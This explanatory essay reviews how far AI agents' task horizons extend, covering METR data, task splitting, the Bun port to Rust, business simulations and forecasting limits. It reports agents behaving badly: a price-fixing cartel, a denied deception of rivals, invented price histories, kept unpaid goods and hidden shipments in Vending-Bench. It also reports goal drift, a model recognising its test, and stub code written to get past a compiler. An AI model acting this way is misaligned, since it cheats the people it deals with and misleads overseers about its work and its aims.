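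Cotra thinks splitting a long project into short tasks probably won't fully work, because people benefit from an understanding of the whole project that task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project well enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient, so they could do far more planning and documentation than human teams.

How much division helps depends largely on whether the part that is hardest to divide grows with the project. If that part never takes more than a few weeks, an agent with a horizon of a few weeks can complete projects of any length. If dividing a project always takes a third as long as the project, as in Cotra's example, division only cuts the required horizon to a third. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, or less than six months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time in press reports of METR's November update.

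### Cotra's guess of 100 hours

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it.

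The November result neither confirms nor rules out that guess. Faisal reports a time horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in early September, which would grow to about 85 hours by the end of December at the reported pace. Cotra's January forecast therefore looks too low and her March guess slightly high, though the uncertainty in METR's measurements is much larger than the gap between 85 and 100 hours. The new suite also has more open-ended tasks than the one she had in mind.

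Her argument also suggests that human task time may stop being a good measure. Her colleague Tom proposed instead using the calendar time a large team would need. Suppose such a team needs 200 hours for a project that would take one person 2,000, and 400 hours for one that would take one person 20,000. Doubling an agent's horizon in team time from 200 hours to 400 would then multiply its horizon in solo time by ten. If Tom is right, METR's usual measure should start to grow faster than exponentially at about the task length the best models have now reached.

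### If each doubling is easier than the last

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the one before. An agent moving from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks has to learn to plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes. An agent that can already manage its own work for months has nearly all the skills it would need to do so for years.

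The table shows how much this matters. All four columns start from the reported horizon of one working week. In the last two columns, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% or 20% less time than the one before.

| 50% horizon | Tripling every year | Doubling every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% faster | Each doubling 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 15 months | 7 months | 7 months | 6 months |
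| 1 working year | 43 months | 20 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| 10 working years | 68 months | 32 months | 22 months | 16 months |
| 100 working years | 93 months | 44 months | 26 months | 17 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times are 3.6 months, 3.24, 2.92 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after three years. If each doubling takes 20% less time, that happens after a year and a half. An agent has an infinite horizon if its success rate stays above 50% however long the task, which doesn't require infinite ability.

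We can't yet tell these curves apart from the measurements. The first two doublings take 7.2 months in total with steady growth and 6.8 months if each doubling is 10% faster than the one before, a difference of about 11 days. Steady doubling fit METR's original data better than a curve that reaches infinity. Growth has sped up since then, but a single change of pace could explain that just as well as continuous acceleration could.

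Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 release, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. This possible slowdown is why the table includes the first column.

The starting point matters about as much as the shape of the curve. On requests from OpenAI's own researchers, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of only about 2 hours 13 minutes. At the reported pace, growing from there to one working week would take 15 months, and the times in the table would start only after that.

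### Why splitting a task isn't enough

Dividing a task creates more chances to fail. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a success curve as steep as Claude Opus 4.5's, it should complete about 90% of one-hour tasks. But if a 40-hour project consisted of 40 such tasks that all had to succeed, the model would finish the project only about 1% of the time.

Dividing a project into pieces helps when something can detect a failed piece and run it again. With three independent attempts at each piece, the success rate per piece rises from 90% to 99.9%, and the rate for the whole project rises to about 96%. However, METR's repeated runs suggest that attempts at the same task are far from independent, so an agent that fails once will often fail again.

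Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting and checking to an extreme. They used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested at Apple had failed at about eight disks. Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position.

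For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since a long answer usually meant that the model had become confused. This is the chance of completing the whole task without an error:

P = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

- P is the probability that every move is right.
- p is the probability that a single answer is right.
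- k is the lead an answer needs to win the vote.
- s is the number of moves.

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, accepting the first answer for each move has practically no chance of success. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. If one answer in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would still give about 98%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task a thousand times as long needs a few more votes per move.

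The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, which is nearly true for the Tower of Hanoi. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting.

### Steps that voting can't fix

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that the same approach fails on a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of pieces swap places along a row by sliding into the empty square or jumping over each other. With 13 pieces a side, the puzzle takes only 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini got most of the moves right almost every time, but it got a few of them wrong more than half the time, often because it lost count in a long row of identical pieces.

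Voting makes errors more likely on moves where the model favors a wrong answer. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, the right one wins only 23% of the time when the vote ends at a lead of three, and less than 2% of the time when it ends at a lead of ten. Each call receives only the current position, so later calls can't detect an earlier mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

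Their method, LEAD, uses slightly larger pieces when the model seems unsure. It first asks the model for the next move several separate times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. Otherwise, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards sequences that contradict the moves already made and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. Looking ahead can expose a mistake, and starting earlier can prevent it. In one test, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when its answer began with that move, but every time when its answer began two moves earlier.

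With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces a side in 76% of runs, whereas splitting the task into single moves had failed beyond 11 a side. LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, nearly five times as many as voting on single moves. The best subtask can therefore be longer than one move, and its length depends on which moves a particular model gets wrong. These moves largely differed between models.

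Both experiments gave the model the winning strategy in the prompt. The researchers also decided in advance that each step would be one move, and that a description of the board contained everything the next call needed. In most projects, someone has to work out the strategy, the steps and what information to pass between them. If a manager divides an online shop into the wrong pieces, voting on each piece won't fix the mistake, because voting can only check whether a piece matches its description.

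Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish insight (coming up with plans and strategies) from execution, and they tested only execution. They report promising early results from a version in which agents propose and vote on how to split a problem, but they tried it on multiplying large numbers, where good ways to split the work are well known.

### The port of Bun

A much larger project divided well into smaller parts in May 2026. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, had 535,496 lines written in a programming language called Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had kept occurring in Bun. Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that agents based on Anthropic's Claude did this in 11 days under his supervision. He estimates that three engineers who knew the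 code well would have needed about a year, or some 6,000 hours in total. The computation would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days, with at most four at once and 16 agents in each. He first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and agents compiled a second guide on how long each piece of data should stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning.

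Several features of the job made this division possible. The old program was split into files, and each new file could copy the behaviour of an old one. The overall design stayed the same, so the agents didn't have to agree on a new one. The compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors that Sumner could divide among 64 agents. Above all, Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same suite of more than a million checks could test the new version.

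Sumner still had to manage the work. Within about two minutes of starting on all the files, agents were disrupting each other's work by running commands that affected the whole project, so he had to ban those commands. Later, some agents wrote empty stand-ins for functions that wouldn't compile. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. The new version passed every test on all six platforms, but it introduced 19 known faults, which have since been fixed.

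Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success. The result is still strong evidence that agents can complete thousands of hours of divisible work. It doesn't show that they have a time horizon of thousands of hours, because a person chose the project, planned how to divide it and corrected the process. One success is also not enough to estimate how often agents would succeed at such projects.

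### What gets lost in the division

Even Bun had parts that agents couldn't work on separately. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 packages, but many parts of the old code depended on each other in circles. Agents had to examine the whole program and decide where the tangled code should go before others could fix individual packages. Among 100 parts, there are 4,950 pairs that could affect each other. Dividing the work saves effort only if most of those pairs don't affect each other and someone knows which ones do.

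Workers also learn things on the job that they never write down. An agent that starts each piece with an empty context is like a new hire. If some code takes 20 hours to learn, and 20 new people each do one piece of a 160-hour project, they could spend 400 hours learning the code. Agents read much faster than people, and good guides save them time. But Sumner's guide drew on his experience with Bun since 2021, and nobody has that kind of experience with a new project.

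Bun's goal stayed fixed, because the new program had to do what the old one did. In many projects the goal changes as people see the first results, and a division of the work that made sense in the first week may be wrong by the third. Agents can partly deal with this by choosing each piece of work only after checking the last one, as the harness from Ma and colleagues does. On 34 long desktop tasks, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate from 20% to 34%. But the managing agent still compares progress with the original request, so it could finish a product that people no longer want.

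Checking each part of a project can't replace testing the whole. After the agents had translated all of Bun's files and two reviewers had examined every line, the program still didn't work at all. Sumner could find and fix the remaining problems because he had a million checks for the finished program. Tests can show whether an online shop's checkout charges the right amount, but not whether customers will come back. A managing agent would have to judge that, and in METR's November update models were worse at judgement than at coding.

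## How do AI systems compare with people over long stretches of time?

People also fail more often on longer tasks, but Toby Ord's Weibull fits suggest that their success rate falls more slowly than that of AI agents (k is about 0.37 for people and 0.6 for agents). If an agent and a person each completed half of a set of four-hour tasks, then on those fits the agent would complete 82% of half-hour tasks and the person 73%. At 32 hours, the agent would complete 9% and the person 22%. The human estimate is rough because METR timed so few people on each task, but the same pattern appeared when METR gave people and agents equal time on the same problems.

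### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended research-engineering problems in machine learning. Each attempt earns a score instead of a pass or fail, so extra time can always help. When both had two hours, the best agents scored higher than the experts, but the experts overtook them when both had more time.

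One likely reason is that an agent can read the code and try its first idea within minutes, while a person may need much of the two hours to understand the problem. After that, people gained far more than agents from each additional hour. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out, though, that METR let the experts use language models, so RE-Bench compared agents working alone with people who could ask an AI for help.

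The point at which people overtake agents has probably moved since then, because Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on the RE-Bench problems in METR's time-horizon suite. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of people and 2026 models across all the time budgets, so it's unclear whether people still do better when both get several days.

Later benchmarks don't settle this either. In PaperBench, from April 2025, agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. People with PhDs in the field scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long, and their score came from the best of three attempts.

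### Equal hours, equal attempts or equal money

An AI system can also use a fixed number of hours for one long attempt or many short ones. The METR researcher joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the RE-Bench team expected agents' scores to level off with more attempts, but the scores kept rising. A single long attempt usually leveled off, but a harness could run many short attempts and keep the best one.

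If one attempt in ten produces a good solution, 20 attempts will produce at least one 88% of the time. An agent with eight hours may therefore do much better with sixteen half-hour attempts than with one long one. This works on RE-Bench because agents can usually see their scores as they go. It wouldn't help a shopkeeper choose a strategy for the year, because she can't repeat the year and keep the best result.

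Agents also don't always use the time they get. In PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a language model by further training, but several stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. joelbkr suggests letting agents work until their scores stop improving, or until they have cost as much as a person would. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning problems, an agent spends at most a few dollars on a problem that might cost hundreds of dollars in human work. With the same budget as a person, agents would probably do much better than their published scores suggest.

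### The cost of an hour's work

Agents don't always do better than people on the same budget. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results to calculate what agents cost for each hour a person would need to do the task. An agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour by this measure, however quickly it works.

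Each agent's cost per hour falls at first as tasks get longer, reaches a minimum that Ord calls the sweet spot, and then climbs steeply as the agent approaches the longest tasks it can do. People's cost per hour hardly changes with task length, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

| | Lower cost per hour | Cost per hour near the limit of its ability |
|---|---|---|
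| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Software engineer | $120 | about $120 |

At these rates, a 45-minute task would cost about $10 with GPT-5, while a two-hour task would cost $240 with either GPT-5 or the engineer. But GPT-5 would fail about half of the two-hour tasks. Even if every failure were due to chance and retrying could fix it, each finished task would cost $480 on average, and someone would still have to identify the failed attempts.

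Ord concluded that the longest measured horizons depend partly on unsustainably high spending, so practical use will fall increasingly behind METR's trend. He called his evidence moderate. The chart covers only a few models, and METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models, so their real costs might be several times lower. At a third of the price, GPT-5 would cost $160 per finished two-hour task, less than the engineer would cost.

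The port of Bun shows that long projects don't have to be expensive. By Sumner's estimates, the computation cost $27.50 per hour of human task time, less than a quarter of Ord's rate for an engineer. The agents worked on small pieces, which may have kept each piece well below the length at which costs climb. The estimate excludes Sumner's own time, and a project that is harder to divide could cost far more.

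### Six months with a vending machine

In RE-Bench, an agent can see its score rise as it works. Business simulations test something closer to long-term planning, because a decision can affect the business for weeks. In the original *Vending-Bench*, from February 2025, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with 12 slots. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and has the machine restocked. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines daily sales from prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products.

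Each model did five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and the longest run covered 222 simulated days. The human baseline was one person who had never seen the task and played for five hours through the same kind of text interface. The scores below include cash and unsold stock.

| | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 |
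| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini both beat the person on average, but they also ran for longer. Sonnet's runs lasted roughly 124 simulated days and o3-mini's roughly 107, while the person got through only 67. Sonnet gained about $14 per day, the person $5 and o3-mini $4. At those rates, the person would have come second if all three had run for the same number of days.

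Every model had runs that collapsed, and most collapses began with the same small mistake. A supplier would give a delivery date, and the agent would try to restock on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived, and fail. A person could have checked again later, but the agents treated the failure as a crisis.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the $2 daily fee kept going out, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats, eventually allowing one second to pay. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of using its tools, and did only that for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash had stopped running its business, but hundreds of messages later it picked out the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made more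 sales.

A shortage of memory doesn't explain these collapses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its context filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its context did. GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. The person's advantage was reliability, although one run isn't enough to tell how reliable people are. Afterward, the person thought bankruptcy would have been very unlikely however many times they repeated the task.

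### A year with dishonest suppliers

The current version lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. The table combines averages from two Andon Labs sources, the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

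| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | just over $8,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | just under $5,500 |

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made about twice as much profit as Opus 4.6, released in February. Even the weakest model in the table turned $500 into more than $5,000, on average, in a harder simulation than the one early models had failed. But newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5.

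Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, four times Astra's balance, and concludes that the top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 rather than having a person play. The company assumed that a good player would stock the most profitable product the models had found, talk suppliers into halving their prices and use the first 60 days of sales data to find the best arrangement, then make $206 a day for the rest of the year. The calculation shows that the models have plenty of room to improve, but a typical shopkeeper might also fall well short of $63,000.

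### Competing with other agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, so each agent's best price depends on what the others charge. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other. Sol won three, and its final balance averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus and $7,930 for Grok. Sol's balance was 27% lower than when it ran alone, Grok's was 25% lower and Opus's only 12% lower, so Grok lost the lead it had held over Opus.

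Opus 4.6 had used some long-running tactics in an earlier Arena test. It organised a price-fixing cartel, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied it. These tactics required it to consider how its rivals would respond. But its rivals were all AI agents, so the results can't show how well the tactics would work against human shopkeepers.

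### Five hundred days running a start-up

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) uses a simulation with longer delays and more decisions. An agent starts with $1 million and runs a software company called NovaMind for 500 days. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. Spending reduces cash at once, but the benefits may take weeks to appear. The agent has to infer how satisfied customers are from cancellations, complaints and other records. Competitors improve over time, customers' tastes change, and the economy goes through booms and slumps.

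The researchers ran each of 16 models three times and compared their best results with a program that followed a few fixed rules. The program kept prices constant, focused on a small set of customer groups and adjusted the company's computing capacity to recent use.

| | Final cash in the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
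| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |

No other model finished above the starting $1 million. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through its best run and lost nearly all of it. The fixed rules had an advantage because the researchers tried many versions in the simulation and reported the best one, whereas the agents had to learn about the market while running the company. Still, no agent found a strategy as good as this simple and very profitable one.

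Length was only part of the problem. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still ended with less than it started with. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to coordinate decisions even towards a near goal. But early spending also has less time to pay off in 50 days, which makes the short version harder in one respect. Removing the competitor made the full task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so much of the difficulty came from a market that kept changing.

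The better models looked ahead. Every simulated week, each agent had to predict how much cash it would have four weeks later, and the early forecasts of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were far more accurate than those of three weak models. The two stronger models' notes also contained more plans for what to do if conditions changed. Fable 5 was still revising its strategy near the end, while Opus 4.8 became passive once it had built up some cash.

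The end date also affects which strategy looks best. GPT-5.6 Sol's company had no customers left by day 420, but it finished second among the models because only cash counted. An owner who wanted the company to survive into a third year would prefer Fable 5's result by much more than the $1.3 million difference in cash.

CEO-Bench has no human comparison. *AutoVend* lists several other recent simulations of businesses, including online shops and a supermarket, but we can't tell from their scores whether agents are better than people unless people run the same business under the same conditions.

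### Keeping to an assigned goal

An agent can also fail over a long run by gradually shifting away from its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. An investment agent told only to maximise profit has drifted if it starts giving up returns to favour companies with low emissions. Drift can also come from the work itself. An agent that has to save cash before it can invest may keep saving after it has enough.

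*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how far agents drifted from their assigned goals over more than 100,000 tokens, by comparing agents facing competing goals with a neutral baseline. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long run and something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. They seemed to drift partly because they increasingly copied patterns from their own earlier actions as the context grew.

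Newer agents resist direct pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had agents maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly held to that goal under pressure, but when their context contained the actions of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. Reasoning models in the running-total test weren't affected by earlier arithmetic mistakes, so resistance to one kind of bad history evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

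A company that used agents for years would probably replace the model several times, and each new model would take over the old one's records. CEO-Bench's harness cleared the agent's context every simulated week and kept only a memory file and the original instructions. Clearing the context should limit drift caused by old actions, but an agent could still write a changed goal into the memory file and pass it on.

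### From a simulated year to a real shop

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of running a vending business, but its decisions mostly require planning only days or weeks ahead. Deliveries arrive within days, and the effect of a new price starts to show the next morning. High scores are therefore good evidence that current agents can keep a simple business going through millions of tokens of routine work, which most early models couldn't do. They are much weaker evidence that an agent could decide which business to be in five years from now.

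The simulated market is also far simpler than a real one. In the original version, a product's sales depended largely on three hidden numbers: its usual price, its normal sales and how strongly demand responds to price changes. An agent can learn a lot about them by trying different prices, and they stay the same all year, whereas a real shop's customers may want different things from one summer to the next.

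Some agents know about the simulation from their training. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, but its score doesn't show how boldly it would run a real shop. A model that remembered how the test works could also score higher than its ability warrants.

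Dishonesty may be more profitable in the simulation than in real life. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when negotiating with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers might sue or warn others. Chen and colleagues raise the related problem that suppliers played by language models can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would accept.

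Real shops avoid these problems but produce much less data. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing products and ordering them from wholesalers. Anthropic described the result as close to success, with some curious failures. By August 2025, Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner on the project, was operating seven machines, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The machines had made more than $14,000 in sales, not profit, from over 500 customers.

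Real customers also behave in ways that the formula for simulated sales leaves out. They often persuade Andon Labs' machines to give them things for free. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent ran a large vending kiosk while another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the experiments grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

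Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents invent real businesses and try to make a profit. Eight of the businesses on its page, including a same-day service for funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. New businesses often lose money at first, so some of these may yet turn out to be good ideas. Finding out could take months or years, whereas a simulated year takes hours.

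## How far ahead does greater skill help?

In November 2022, Barak and Edelman argued that skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one has to plan. They expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, because a company's fortunes over several years depend on many people whose behaviour is hard to predict.

One argument is that greater skill helps most at intermediate horizons. As the horizon lengthens, predictions need more skill and data, and even the best ones become less accurate. Eventually the system becomes unpredictable, and the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule, such as guessing the long-run average. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, similarly advises forecasters to concentrate on the "Goldilocks zone" between questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that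 nobody can answer.

### When errors double

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. A forecaster who knows the rules perfectly will still go wrong eventually, because no measurement of the starting state is exact. If errors double at a fixed rate, a forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(E / e)

- T is the number of days the forecast stays useful.
- d is the number of days in which the error doubles.
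- e is the error in the first measurement.
- E is the largest error a useful forecast can have.

If errors double every d days, measuring ten times as precisely extends the forecast by d × log₂ 10 days, or about 3.32 × d. When errors double every two days, that is about 6.6 days. Measuring a hundred times as precisely adds 13.3 days, and a thousand times as precisely adds about 20. Each extra week requires measurements about 11 times as precise.

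The table compares two forecasters whose errors double every two days. The second starts with a tenth of the first one's error. Guessing the seasonal average gives an error of 32, so neither needs to do worse than that.

| Days ahead | Ordinary measurement | Ten times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 14 | 32 | 13 |
| 17 | 32 | 32 |

The better forecaster has a huge advantage on day 10 and none on day 17.

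Better measurement may extend weather forecasts by less than this, because very small errors grow faster than large ones (the butterfly effect in its strict sense). If the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds 6.6 days, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed about 13 days.

### The weather two weeks ahead

Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 study, in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later estimates are only slightly longer. A 2019 study found that reducing errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

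Forecasts have improved a lot within that limit. By a common rule of thumb, the range of useful forecasts has grown by about a day per decade. Satellites and computers improved exponentially over the same period, so this slow, steady gain is roughly what the formula predicts.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now beat the best physics-based weather models on a wide range of measures for forecasts of up to two weeks, while using far less computation. The AI models learned from about 40 years of weather records, although one earlier estimate had put the data needed at 10³⁰ years.

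AI weather models are much less dependable beyond two weeks. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year each. Many became unstable, with values that grew without limit, drifted away from realistic weather or lost the cycle of the seasons.

Vonich and Hakim question whether the two-week limit is real. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to forecast weather from 2020 retrospectively. After each run they compared the result with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and ran the model again. The adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. When they fitted the starting states to 32 days of weather, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33.

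Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required knowing the outcome. Some of the adjustments made up for GraphCast's own faults. At four days, the new starting states cut GraphCast's error by 62%, but cut that of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. Vonich and Hakim present their result as proof that such starting states exist and leave open whether anyone can find them in advance.

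Researchers also dispute what AI weather models learn. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one to predict past weather from present weather. It stayed useful for 6.5 days, against 9.1 for the forward version. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, because running friction in reverse makes small errors grow extremely fast. They attribute both this result and the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. When they ran the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward an hour at a time instead of a day, its errors grew much more like those in physics-based models, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2 days instead of 9.3. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four newer models still miss the rapid early growth of very small errors.

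Vonich and Hakim think this may be less of a fault than it seems. Because they compared their forecasts with real weather, they suggest that errors in small details may have little effect on large-scale patterns. If they are right, the true limit is more than two weeks ahead. For now, weather fits Barak and Edelman's graph, because greater skill has helped a great deal within two weeks but nobody has shown how to use it for daily forecasts a month ahead.

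The limit also depends on the question. A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain in London on 14 July next year can still be confident that July will be warmer than January. A farmer deciding what to plant mostly needs the second kind of forecast.

### World politics 25 years ahead

Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project mostly tested forecasts of one to five years. Experts struggled to beat either well-informed people from other fields or a simple extrapolation of past frequencies. Accuracy fell as the forecast period lengthened, though how fast it fell depended on the region and the subject.

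A few participants had also made longer forecasts, which nobody could score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, these participants estimated the chance that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change.

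A follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), measures how well the forecasters told events from non-events. For nuclear weapons, for example, the score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that acquired them than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
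|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead grew from 0.05 to 0.08 as they forecast further ahead. Barak and Edelman's graph is consistent with this if skill still helps at 25 years. But in that case, skill can help much further ahead than they imply when they compare engineers with chief executives. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, however far ahead they forecast, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast.

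Political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the contrast to how regular the causes are. A specialist can ask whether a government has the technology to build a bomb and whether its leaders would gain from doing so, but borders change for reasons that differ from case to case. In Treisman's view, expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them. He also says the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict over the long run than the short run.

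These results come from only 47 forecasters, 15 of them nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. The specialists had given Iran a 52% chance of doing so within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues say the specialists' advantage would have disappeared if Iran had acquired them and its neighbours had followed. The researchers had also deliberately chosen slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. The study is good evidence that expertise can sometimes improve 25-year forecasts, but it can't show how often.

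Over shorter periods, skilled forecasters can predict much further ahead than others. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

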